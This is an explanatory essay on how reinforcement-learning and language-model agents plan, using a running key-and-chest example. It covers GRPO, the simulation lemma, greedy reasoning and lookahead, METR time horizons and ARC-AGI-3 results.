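Suppose the game's designer has made the key a decoration and the chest impossible to open. The agent reasons as before, picks up the key and ends with 0 instead of 1. Trying the key was reasonable, but the agent may keep doing it. A Q-learner would lower its estimate of the value of fetching the key after a few wasted trips. A language agent whose weights are fixed and whose context is cleared between episodes will write the same plan every time. To change its plan, it needs a note from an earlier attempt or further training.

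The last column of the table above gives results from a test of something close to this. Corrêa and colleagues replaced the name of every action, property and object with a random string, so that nothing was recognisable as a truck or a block. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks, so the names had been giving it some help. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, but it solved only seven fewer tasks across the four it never recognised.

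Other recent results are mixed. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) used four datasets from PlanBench, an older and easier set of planning tests. Two of the four disguise the names. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97 percent without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse without help than with the paper's PDDL-based method, which brought it to 100 percent on three of the four datasets.

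These tests are easier than the room with the decorative key because a random name gives the model no information, whereas a familiar one can mislead it. The tests also state all the rules, so a model that reasons carefully doesn't need the names. In the room, nobody tells the agent what the key does, so it has to try the key to find out.

### Training the words

The simplest way to train a planner is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect worked trajectories of thoughts and actions, then adjust the model to make each piece of text and each action more likely given what came before. Yao and colleagues did this with 3,000 trajectories in which ReAct had reached the right answer. ReAct had been the worst of four methods for prompting Google's smaller PaLM models, but it became the best after fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with ReAct beat every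 method of prompting the 62-billion-parameter model.

Imitation can only teach what the trajectories contain. Reinforcement learning lets the model generate its own text and actions, and then makes whatever led to a high return more likely. PPO can do this, but it needs a critic, which is often a second network as large as the first. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without one. It runs the same task several times and compares each return with the group's average:

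Â = (return − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose an agent runs the start room four times and picks the key twice and the coin twice. The returns are 8.1, 8.1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 4.55 and a standard deviation of 3.55. The key episodes get an advantage of +1 and the coin episodes −1. GRPO then applies the same clipped update as PPO. If all four episodes had ended at the chest, every advantage would be 0 and the agent would learn nothing from the group.

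In this basic form, everything the agent wrote and did in an episode receives the same advantage. If the episode ended well, a sentence that correctly connects the key to the chest becomes more likely, and so does a false remark about the wallpaper. Over many episodes the effects on irrelevant remarks should average out, but in a long task it is hard to tell which of hundreds of steps mattered. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a critical and largely unsolved problem.

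GRPO, like PPO, is model-free because it doesn't require the language model to predict what an action will lead to. A language agent may still write such predictions, and training will reinforce them if they help it earn reward.

Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train a model's planning explicitly. The model first learned to follow plans from a stronger model, then to write better plans, and finally to do both together. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average score over six benchmarks was 41.7 for ReAct prompting, 63.8 for imitation, 63.3 for ordinary GRPO and 70.4 for the staged training. On the two benchmarks that the training had not covered, ordinary GRPO beat imitation and the staged training did best. However, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the training environments and judged success both during training and in the final evaluation. Some of the gain may come from learning to produce what DeepSeek-V3 rates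 as success.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes train an agent without a first stage of imitation. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained open models this way in environments that included websites, games and simulated experiments. They limited the agent to a few turns at first and gradually allowed more, so it learned simple tasks reliably before it explored long ones. Models such as Qwen2.5-7B gained an average of 33.65 points.

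### Planning as finding a path

These experiments show that reinforcement learning improves planning, but the models are too large for anyone to see exactly why. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem small enough to analyse, in which each state is a node in a graph and each permitted action is an edge. The model receives a starting node and a target, and has to write out a path between them. The main experiments used a single-layer transformer and a random graph of 100 nodes. The model trained on about 20 percent of the connected pairs, with ten randomly generated paths for each, and was tested on the rest.

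Their analysis assumes that the model picks the next node from the current node and the target alone, which matched the trained model's attention pattern. Under this assumption, imitation makes the probability of each next node equal to its frequency in the training paths that had the same target and current node. If nine out of ten of those paths took a detour, the model takes it 90 percent of the time. If no training path had that combination of target and current node, the model's output could be anything.

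Suppose some training texts about the start room describe the way from the start to the front of the chest, and others begin at the chest and describe how to open it. A person would combine the two. A model trained by imitation has never seen "open the chest" as the target from the start, so its training does not determine the first step. It has learned which things occur together. Wang and colleagues call such solutions spurious because they can fit the data without capturing how the graph is connected.

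If a correct path gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, the policy-gradient update is identical to imitation of the correct paths that the model has just generated. The model sometimes finds a correct path that the original data lacked, and then trains on it. In the experiments, policy gradients improved accuracy on new pairs, while continued imitation on the fixed data steadily reduced it.

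But the model also loses variety. Suppose two routes to the chest both earn a reward of 1, and the model writes each half the time. A batch of ten attempts may happen to contain six of one route, and the update then makes that route more likely. Each route's score stays the same on average, but chance moves the scores apart and nothing brings them back together, so the probability concentrates on fewer routes. By the end of training, the model wrote only one path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs had begun to fall.

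This result applies to the plain method, which doesn't subtract an average. GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group succeeds, so this particular drift should stop at that point, though the model may already have lost much of its variety.

A common remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its original policy, with a strength λ. In the theory, training then converges to a policy in which each step's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(v/λ), where v is the chance that the step belongs to a correct path. Suppose the original model picks the key 10 percent of the time and the target is the open chest, so v is 1 for the key and 0 for the coin. The trained model picks the key more than 99.9 percent of the time at λ = 0.1, but only 23 percent of the time at λ = 1. The penalty therefore preserves the original model's mistakes as well as its variety.

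Q-learning can keep the variety without that drawback. Wang and colleagues treated the model's score for each next node as a Q-value, gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and subtracted 1 for every impossible move. The scores then settle at 1 for a step that is permitted and leads towards the target, 0 for a step that meets only one of those conditions, and −1 for a step that meets neither. All the good routes score equally, so training doesn't push the model to drop any of them. The model can also learn from paths that an older version of itself produced.

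The penalty for impossible moves is essential. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only complete, correct paths, Q-learning's accuracy fell to almost zero. The Q-learner in the start room didn't need the penalty because walls blocked its impossible moves. A model that writes paths can write "start, chest" even though that move is impossible. The update then gives the jump the value of the place where it lands, and possible and impossible moves end up with the same score.

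Wang and colleagues also checked their findings on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks. Four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways, and the model trained on 50,000 paths between these arrangements. Imitation missed some of the permitted moves, especially rare ones. Policy gradients recovered more of them, and Q-learning recovered nearly all. This measures whether the model has learned which moves are allowed, but it doesn't test planning between new pairs of arrangements, because every pair was in the training data. The model was also a one-layer network, which is far simpler than GPT-5.

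### Deciding when to plan

An agent also has to decide how often to write a plan. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) weigh the benefit of a new plan against its drawbacks. The benefit is the expected return with the new plan minus the expected return with the old one. The drawbacks include the extra text, the delay, and the instability from changing course too often. An agent halfway down the passage that reconsiders the coin at every step may never reach the chest.

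They tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, and in a graph that the agent can only partly see. They had Llama-3.3-70B, without extra training, plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never, and ran each setting 100 times. In both environments, the agent did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. In the graph, it doubled back most often when it planned at every step, and it also doubled back a lot when it never planned.

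Asking the model to plan only when necessary didn't work, because it tended to plan either always or never. So Paglieri and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide when to plan. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 Crafter games in which the 70B model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. They then trained it with PPO. At each step, it could write a new plan before acting or act on the old one. For comparison, they put another copy through the same stages with all the plans removed from the games.

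| Model and training | When it plans | Crafter score | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, prompted | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, prompted | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, prompted | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, imitation | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, imitation | Chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, PPO only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, PPO only | Chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
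| 8B, imitation then PPO | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, imitation then PPO | Chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The 70B model did clearly worse when it planned at every step than when it planned every four steps, but about as well as when it never planned. Frequent planning hurt some other models more. The untrained 8B model got sharply worse the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got sharply worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the markers around the plan with those it uses for its own reasoning. Paglieri and colleagues describe ReAct as always planning, which is true of its question-answering version, but in the longer tasks Yao and colleagues had already let the model choose when to write a thought.

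The trained 8B model slightly outscored the best 70B setting while using 85 percent less text. Imitation was essential because, with PPO alone, the freedom to plan made the agent worse. This doesn't necessarily contradict the success of Xi and colleagues, whose agents didn't have to learn when to replace a plan. The training also made the agent better at following instructions. With plans written by a person, it collected a diamond and completed the game, which it never managed alone.

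In a further experiment, Paglieri and colleagues penalized the agent for every token in its plans. It planned less often and wrote shorter plans, but its score hardly changed. The researchers suggest that, with enough training, much of the agent's planning had moved from the text into its weights.

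## How far ahead can each kind of agent plan?

The chest is three actions away from the start room. Suppose we lengthen the passage so that it takes a hundred actions to walk. A model-free agent now has to learn from a reward that arrives long after the choice that led to it. A model-based agent has to rely on predictions that get less accurate with every simulated step. A language agent can write "follow the passage to the end" as easily as before, but it then has to carry out a hundred steps without making a mistake it can't repair.

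### Discounting and delayed reward

An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Researchers often call this number the effective horizon, because the endless stream is worth as much as that many undiscounted rewards. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps 37 percent of its value.

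A large reward can affect an agent's choice from well beyond the effective horizon. If the agent must take n actions before the one that opens the chest, the key is worth 10γⁿ and the coin is still worth 1. The key is the better choice up to n = 21 at γ = 0.9, and up to n = 229 at γ = 0.99.

Even with γ very close to 1, the agent still has to learn these values. With a learning rate of 1, each trip to the chest extends the reward's effect on the Q-learner's estimates back by one action, so with the longer passage it needs about a hundred successful trips before its estimate for the key changes. It also has to find the chest first. If every step of the passage offers two doors and the wrong one ends the episode, an agent that chooses at random gets through twenty steps about once in a million episodes.

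A policy gradient method can avoid slowly passing reward information back one step at a time by using the return of the whole episode, but that return includes the effects of everything else that happened. Suppose an early action raises the return by 1, and every later step adds independent random variation with a standard deviation of 1. If ten steps follow the action, the agent needs about 80 episodes with it and 80 without it for the difference in average return to be twice its standard error. If a hundred steps follow, it needs about 800 of each. A lower γ reduces the noise by giving less weight to distant rewards, but it also hides any real effect the early action has on them.

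### Errors in a simulated future

A world model lets the agent consider distant rewards without walking to them, as long as the model is accurate. A standard result called the simulation lemma shows how accurate it has to be. Suppose that in every state the model's predicted reward is wrong by at most ε, and the probability it gives to any set of next states is wrong by at most δ. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Then for any fixed policy, the value computed in the model differs from the true value by at most

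ε/(1 − γ) + γδR_max/(1 − γ)²

The bound follows from analyzing a single step. Let g be the largest gap between the two values in any state. The wrong reward contributes at most ε to g, and the wrong probabilities contribute at most γδ times the largest possible value, R_max/(1 − γ). The gap in the next state contributes at most γg. So g is at most ε + γδR_max/(1 − γ) + γg, and solving for g gives the bound. An agent that picks the best policy according to its model can lose up to twice this much, because the model's value may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the truly best one.

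The first term grows in proportion to the effective horizon and the second with its square. A longer horizon gives the agent more chances to reach a state the model didn't predict, and more reward to lose each time. Suppose R_max is 1, the rewards are exactly right and δ is 1 percent. At γ = 0.9, the value is wrong by at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. At γ = 0.99, the error could be as large as 99 out of a possible 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

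This is a worst case, and actual errors are often smaller. Take an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step but has a 1 percent chance each time of dropping the agent into a pit, where it gets no more reward. A model that leaves out the pit predicts a value of 100 at γ = 0.99, but the true value is about 50. At γ = 0.9 it predicts 10, and the true value is 9.2. The same omission causes a much larger error over the longer horizon, although it changes the agent's behaviour only if it changes which action looks best.

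A neural network model can also do worse than a 1 percent error rate suggests, because the lemma assumes that the limits hold in every state. A network that makes one wrong prediction takes it as the input for the next, and may soon be predicting from states unlike any in its training data, where those limits may not hold. MuZero and Dreamer simulate only a short way ahead and use a learned value for the rest, so for distant rewards they depend on the same slow learning as a model-free agent.

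### Carrying out a long plan

Similar arithmetic applies to an agent that acts on a written plan. If it gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. It finishes a hundred steps about 37 percent of the time if it is 99 percent reliable per step, and about 90 percent of the time if it is 99.9 percent reliable.

Repairing mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. An agent that gets 1 percent of its steps wrong but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes also finishes about 90 percent of the time. Whether a mistake can be fixed depends partly on the task. A programmer's agent can undo a bad edit, but an agent that takes the coin in the start room can't undo that, because the episode ends.

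The formula treats mistakes as independent, but they often aren't. A false assumption at step 3 can spoil every step up to step 40. The formula also does not account for whether the plan is good. An agent can carry out "take the coin" perfectly every time, even when taking the coin is the wrong goal.

### The argument that reasoning is greedy

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that language agents tend to choose the coin because of how they reason. The paper models step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy. In each state, the agent gives every available action a score û(s, a) and takes the action with the highest score. The score measures how good the action looks now and need not reflect the rewards that follow. The paper then proves three propositions about deterministic environments.

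1. Whenever a greedy agent's score prefers one action to another, there is an environment in which the agent gets 0 and the best policy gets as much as you like.
2. Beam search doesn't solve this. A beam search keeps several partial plans at once, but if it ranks them by the same scores, it can still discard the best plan after one step.
3. In some environments where all such agents get 0, an agent that simulates just one step further gets the best possible return.

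Suppose the coin is worthless, the key opens a nearby chest, and the agent scores the coin above the key. Neither action brings an immediate reward. The greedy agent takes the coin because of its higher score and gets 0, however much the chest contains. A beam search that keeps eight plans does no better if there are nine worthless coins, because each of them outscores the key. An agent that simulates two actions ahead finds the reward in the chest, so it picks up the key.

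An agent that simulates further ahead can still miss rewards beyond the point where it stops. Wang and colleagues show that an agent that counts only the rewards from its next k actions loses, in the worst case, at least R_max × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ over an episode of H steps, where the brackets mean rounding down. With H = 101 and R_max = 1, this is 20 for k = 4 and still 10 for k = 9. Their proof uses an environment that always puts the reward one action beyond the end of the simulation. Adding a learned value for the last simulated state, as MuZero does, could avoid the loss.

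To see whether real models fail in this way, Wang and colleagues tested them on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and things. To find the river that runs through a writer's birthplace, an agent follows one link from the writer to the town and another from the town to the river. Each question came with a part of the graph that always contained a path to the answer, so a failure meant that the agent had chosen badly. The diagnostic experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and changed only how the agent chose links. The greedy agent's accuracy fell sharply as questions needed more links, beam search helped a little, and an agent that simulated two steps ahead stayed more accurate.

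Wang and colleagues also marked some first moves as traps, meaning that they score well immediately but put the answer out of reach, or much further away, while some other move still leads to it. Every strategy failed when forced to start with a trap, and the differences between strategies disappeared when every agent was forced to start with a correct move. The failure after a trap follows partly from the definition, since some traps cut off the answer. The result for correct moves is more informative because it suggests that the greedy agent goes wrong mostly in its first choice. But they give no figures for this test, and most of these questions need no more than about four links, so few choices remain after the first.

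The paper's own method, FLARE, runs a Monte Carlo tree search before every action. The language model proposes up to eight actions in each state, and the search runs 16 simulations of up to three steps. The model then compares and scores whole simulated paths, and the search passes those scores back to the earlier actions. The agent takes the best first action and searches again from the state it reaches. In the table, CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA are sets of questions, and the accuracy figures are averages over two agent designs and four models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o).

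| Strategy | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Starts with a trap | First error, average step | Recovers after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

With FLARE, the 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the greedy GPT-4o in five of the six combinations of agent design and question set, and came within 0.1 points in the sixth. So looking ahead made up for a large difference in model size. Traps can't fully explain the differences in accuracy, because beam search fell into them more often than the greedy agent and still answered more questions correctly. Even with FLARE, an agent usually failed after making one mistake.

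### Whether it applies to written reasoning

The propositions are correct for any score that ignores what comes after an action, but it is much less clear that they describe a language model that reasons in words. In the knowledge-graph experiments, the agent that represents reasoning is greedy by construction because it takes the link with the highest immediate score. It can't write freely about where each link might lead.

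The language agent in the start room chooses the key based on a prediction about the future, even though the prediction is only a sentence and the agent does no search. The prediction may be wrong.

The first proposition also shows less about shortsightedness than it seems to. Its proof takes the agent's scores as given and then constructs an environment where they lead to the wrong choice. A fully trained Q-learner would fail in the same way if someone moved the reward from the chest to the coin after training, even though it had learned to value distant rewards. The agent that looks ahead avoids this failure because the proof gives it the true rules of the new environment, so it has none of the model errors that the simulation lemma is about.

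One of the paper's own results suggests that trained reasoning can do much of what explicit search does. Wang and colleagues also ran tests in ALFWorld, the household text game from the ReAct experiments. ReAct succeeded on 61.3 percent of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8 percent. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4 percent without any search. In a test of 200 tasks, the difference between the top two scores is less than one task. Wang and colleagues describe the trained policy as having partial lookahead. This description seems fair, but it makes it hard to maintain that reasoning and planning are fundamentally different.

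Replanning also seems to matter. ReAct with an ordinary tree search, which followed its whole plan without revising it, reached 73.5 percent, about four points less than FLARE.

The models in the knowledge-graph experiments date from 2024 and had little of the reasoning training that later models received. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about two thirds of the planning tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set, which would be very hard for a greedy model, one that judges each step only by how good it looks at the time. Greediness has to be tested separately in each model, since the result for Llama-3.1-8B may not hold for its successors.

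### Writing out what each action does

A more direct test is to train two models on the same tasks and let only one of them write about consequences. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what each had seen. In the crafting tasks they used, the model starts with an inventory that includes useless items and has to combine ingredients over several steps to make a target item. The prompt doesn't contain the recipes, so the model has to have learned them.

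One model predicted each action directly, while the other first wrote out its goal, the recipe for it and any missing ingredients. It then made a missing ingredient its new goal and repeated this until it reached something it could make immediately. In the start room, such a model would write that it needs a key to open the chest and has none, so it should pick one up.

Planning in words raised the success rate from 89.5 to 98.9 percent on tasks of one to five steps, by 39.3 percentage points on tasks of six to eight steps, and by 45.8 points on longer tasks. The direct model learned faster at first and used less text, but its success rate levelled off much lower.

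Written reasoning can bring information about later steps into the current choice, at least in a model trained on examples of such reasoning. Some of the gain may come from the extra text, which gives the model more computation before each action and more to learn from in each example. Men and colleagues didn't include, for comparison, a model that wrote equally long text about something else.

Reliability on individual steps didn't carry over to longer tasks. A model trained only on short tasks solved 89.8 percent of them, or about 96.5 percent reliability per step. If its mistakes were independent, it should have solved about 78 percent of seven-step tasks, but it solved only 0.4 percent of tasks with six to eight steps. The formula pⁿ, where p is the reliability per step and n is the number of steps, applies only if the model can connect the steps, which this one hadn't learned to do.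 When Men and colleagues added 5 percent of the middle-length training data, the share of middle-length tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 0.8 to 51.9 percent.

Poor training examples severely reduced success on long tasks. In some of the training data, the model picked ingredients without any reasoning, and often picked the wrong ones. A model trained on four good styles of planning and four poor ones still solved 68 percent of short tasks but fewer than 1 percent of long ones.

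### When further training extends the horizon

Men and colleagues then tried to repair these models with two kinds of further training. The first, GRPO, rewarded only the final result. In the second, on-policy distillation, the model attempted the task while a stronger teacher gave feedback on every token the model wrote. The table gives the success rate averaged over short, middle and long tasks.

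| Planning styles in the original data | Before | GRPO on short tasks | GRPO on long tasks | Distillation on short tasks | Distillation on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 good | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.2% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| 4 good, 4 poor | 26.1% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.7% | 41.3% |
| 4 good, 8 poor | 15.2% | 22.6% | 13.6% | 33.6% | 33.8% |

A model that had seen only good planning did not improve. Its remaining mistakes concerned particular recipes, and Men and colleagues think such facts are better taught by imitation. A model that had seen both good and bad planning improved under either training method, because it had already learned a good way to plan and training made it use that way more often.

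With mostly poor examples, GRPO helped when the model practised on short tasks and failed when it practised on long ones. Men and colleagues think this is because it is hard to tell which actions in a long attempt deserved the reward. They also found that GRPO's updates became less consistent in direction as tasks got longer, and that in the hardest settings the model didn't change at first. GRPO's formula predicts this lack of change when every attempt in a group fails.

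Distillation doesn't depend on the model ever succeeding, so it worked at every length. But it needs a teacher that plans well, and a teacher that had different recipes for the same items made the student worse. Distillation also reduced variety. In the model with four styles of each kind, it had the higher success rate per attempt, but GRPO solved 53 to 55 percent of tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 46 to 48 percent for distillation.

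These models are tiny and their world consists of made-up recipes, so the percentages won't carry over to a commercial agent. The problem with GRPO probably will, because it comes from the method. One way around it is Xi and colleagues' approach of allowing agents only a few turns at first and then gradually more, so that they succeed often enough early on to learn.

### How long a task can agents finish?

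The best-known measurements for frontier models come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks. They defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time these people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

The horizon has grown very quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's podcast interview with a METR researcher, *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, though the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had to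 guess how long a person would take.

METR has since added much longer tasks in an update published on November 20, 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

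The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

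Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Difficulty therefore rose much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

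A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most practical purposes. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, a horizon of 40 hours at 50 percent success shrinks to about 13 hours at 80 percent and 35 minutes at 99 percent. Horizons may be shorter still in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google found in their own work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the ones the companies found. This is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's direct measurements. However, OpenAI also found that its models do worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

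None of these numbers measures how many steps an agent looks ahead. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of long tasks, separates the number of sequential decisions a task requires from the time it takes a human. The two can differ greatly. A person may need a week to update a thousand similar files but never have to think beyond the next edit. A chess player may spend five minutes on a single move because it only makes sense ten moves later.

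An agent can also finish a long task without looking far ahead if it can check its work along the way. Suppose a week's work takes 1,000 actions. An agent that never fixed its mistakes could make no more than about one per 1,400 actions, on average, to succeed half the time. It seems more likely that the agent makes many more mistakes than that, runs the tests and fixes what failed. Chen and colleagues also report that the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness (the software around the model), so a measured horizon depends partly on the harness.

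Some of METR's newer tasks involve work that is hard to check. In one, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers to use. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of them useful, although the newest models came close to the required standard. A flaw in such a design may show up only after someone has run the whole evaluation, when it is too late to fix easily. The designer therefore has to foresee it, much as the agent in the start room has to think about the chest before it takes the coin.

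## Does a language agent do better when it simulates outcomes first?

To foresee a flaw in a plan, an agent must predict what its actions would lead to. A plan in words may include such predictions, but the agent doesn't have to write or check them. Researchers have therefore given language agents explicit simulators to consult before they act. In 2023, a simulator could enable a model that hardly planned at all to solve most of a set of simple planning problems. By November 2026, the strongest models were finishing unfamiliar games with or without a simulator, and using one mainly let them finish in modestly fewer actions.

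The agent can simulate outcomes by prompting a language model to predict the next state in words, using a model trained specifically for such predictions, or writing the rules of its environment as a program and running it.

### Simulating in words

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, introduced the first approach under the name RAP. One language model both proposes actions and describes the state that each would produce. The harness arranges its answers in a tree and explores them with Monte Carlo tree search, following at each state the action with the highest

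Q(s, a) + w√(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

The constant w sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried actions. Unlike MuZero's rule, this one has no prior.

The search also needs a reward before any move is actually made. For Blocksworld, the block-stacking problem, Hao and colleagues combined the probability the language model gave each move with a score for how many goal conditions the predicted state met. They tested 201 problems, grouped by the number of moves in the shortest solution.

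| Method | Up to 2 moves | Up to 4 moves | Up to 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought, best of ten plans | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 search iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

Sampling ten plans barely helped, so the search did more than give the model extra attempts. But the harness also gave RAP help that chain of thought lacked, by listing the legal moves in each state and comparing every predicted state with the goal. The gains also shrank as problems required more moves. When the worked examples didn't reveal the length of the solution, RAP with the larger Llama-2 70B and ten iterations solved 76 percent of four-move problems but only 9 percent of twelve-move ones.

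Newer models need this support much less, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks showed.

### Trained simulators, programs and what anyone can check

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "text world model" for any simulator that returns its prediction as text. To train one, developers record what happened after many actions and teach a language model to predict it. In text games, the model usually predicts the whole next observation. For web pages, it often predicts only the change, because a page can contain thousands of words and a click changes only a few of them.

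Trained simulators can predict a single step very accurately. Li and colleagues report about 99 percent accuracy in household and science games, where accuracy levels off after training on around 20,000 recorded trajectories. In a simulated web shop, it was still improving at 70,000. Models that simulate from a prompt alone do worse. They identify the correct next state more than 75 percent of the time, but rarely exceed 65 percent when they have to get a whole procedure right.

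In the third approach, the language model writes code to simulate outcomes instead of simulating them itself. The code might have one function that puts the key in the agent's hands and another that opens the chest if the agent holds the key. An ordinary search algorithm can then run the code to try thousands of sequences of actions without calling the language model again.

The three forms differ most in how well anyone can check them. A person can read a prediction in words, and the agent can compare it with what happens next. But the language model generates a new prediction each time, so one correct prediction about the key is weak evidence that the next will be correct. For a trained simulator, developers can measure an error rate on transitions they kept out of training, though the agent can't use that rate to identify which predictions to distrust. The error rate can also mislead.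 Li and colleagues describe predicted shop pages that closely match the real ones but omit the one product the agent needs to buy.

A program gives the same answer every time, and the agent can replay its entire history through it. If the code predicts that the passage leads to the chest but the agent ends up back at the start, the mismatch points to a particular rule, and the agent only has to correct that rule once. But replaying can't test what the agent hasn't yet seen. If the agent has only walked the passage, a program with a full chest and one with an empty chest would both match its history.

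Programs also require an environment whose rules someone can write down. Li and colleagues recommend programs for games and software tools, and language models for open-ended settings. They recommend training the language model when there is enough data and prompting it when there isn't.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence on simulation comes from a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the hidden games,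 which it calls semi-private.

A completed level scores

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number a fairly typical successful person took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent. A level can earn at most 115 percent, later levels count for more, and the total can't exceed 100. Only moves in the game count as actions. The game also waits while the agent thinks, so simulation is free as far as the score is concerned, and any action it saves raises the score.

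Scores rose very quickly. The table shows results on the semi-private games. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) collected most of these results in *Tycho*. In the foundation's standard harness, a model keeps only the visible text of its replies from one turn to the next. The provider's harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Since September, the foundation has also reported results from the provider's harness.

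| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at launch, March 2026) | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (best of models released up to June) | 1.52% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best in the standard harness on November 22) | 81.2% | |
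| GPT-6.2 Astra | | 100.0% |

The early failures were mostly failures to work out the rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and found that the models often noticed what an action did without grasping what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth step that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to paint the target pattern. The models also mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger and other familiar games. In another case, Opus wrongly assumed that a click teleported its character. It finished the first level anyway, so it kept the assumption and got stuck on the second. Looking further ahead wouldn't have helped, because the models would still have been planning with the wrong rules.

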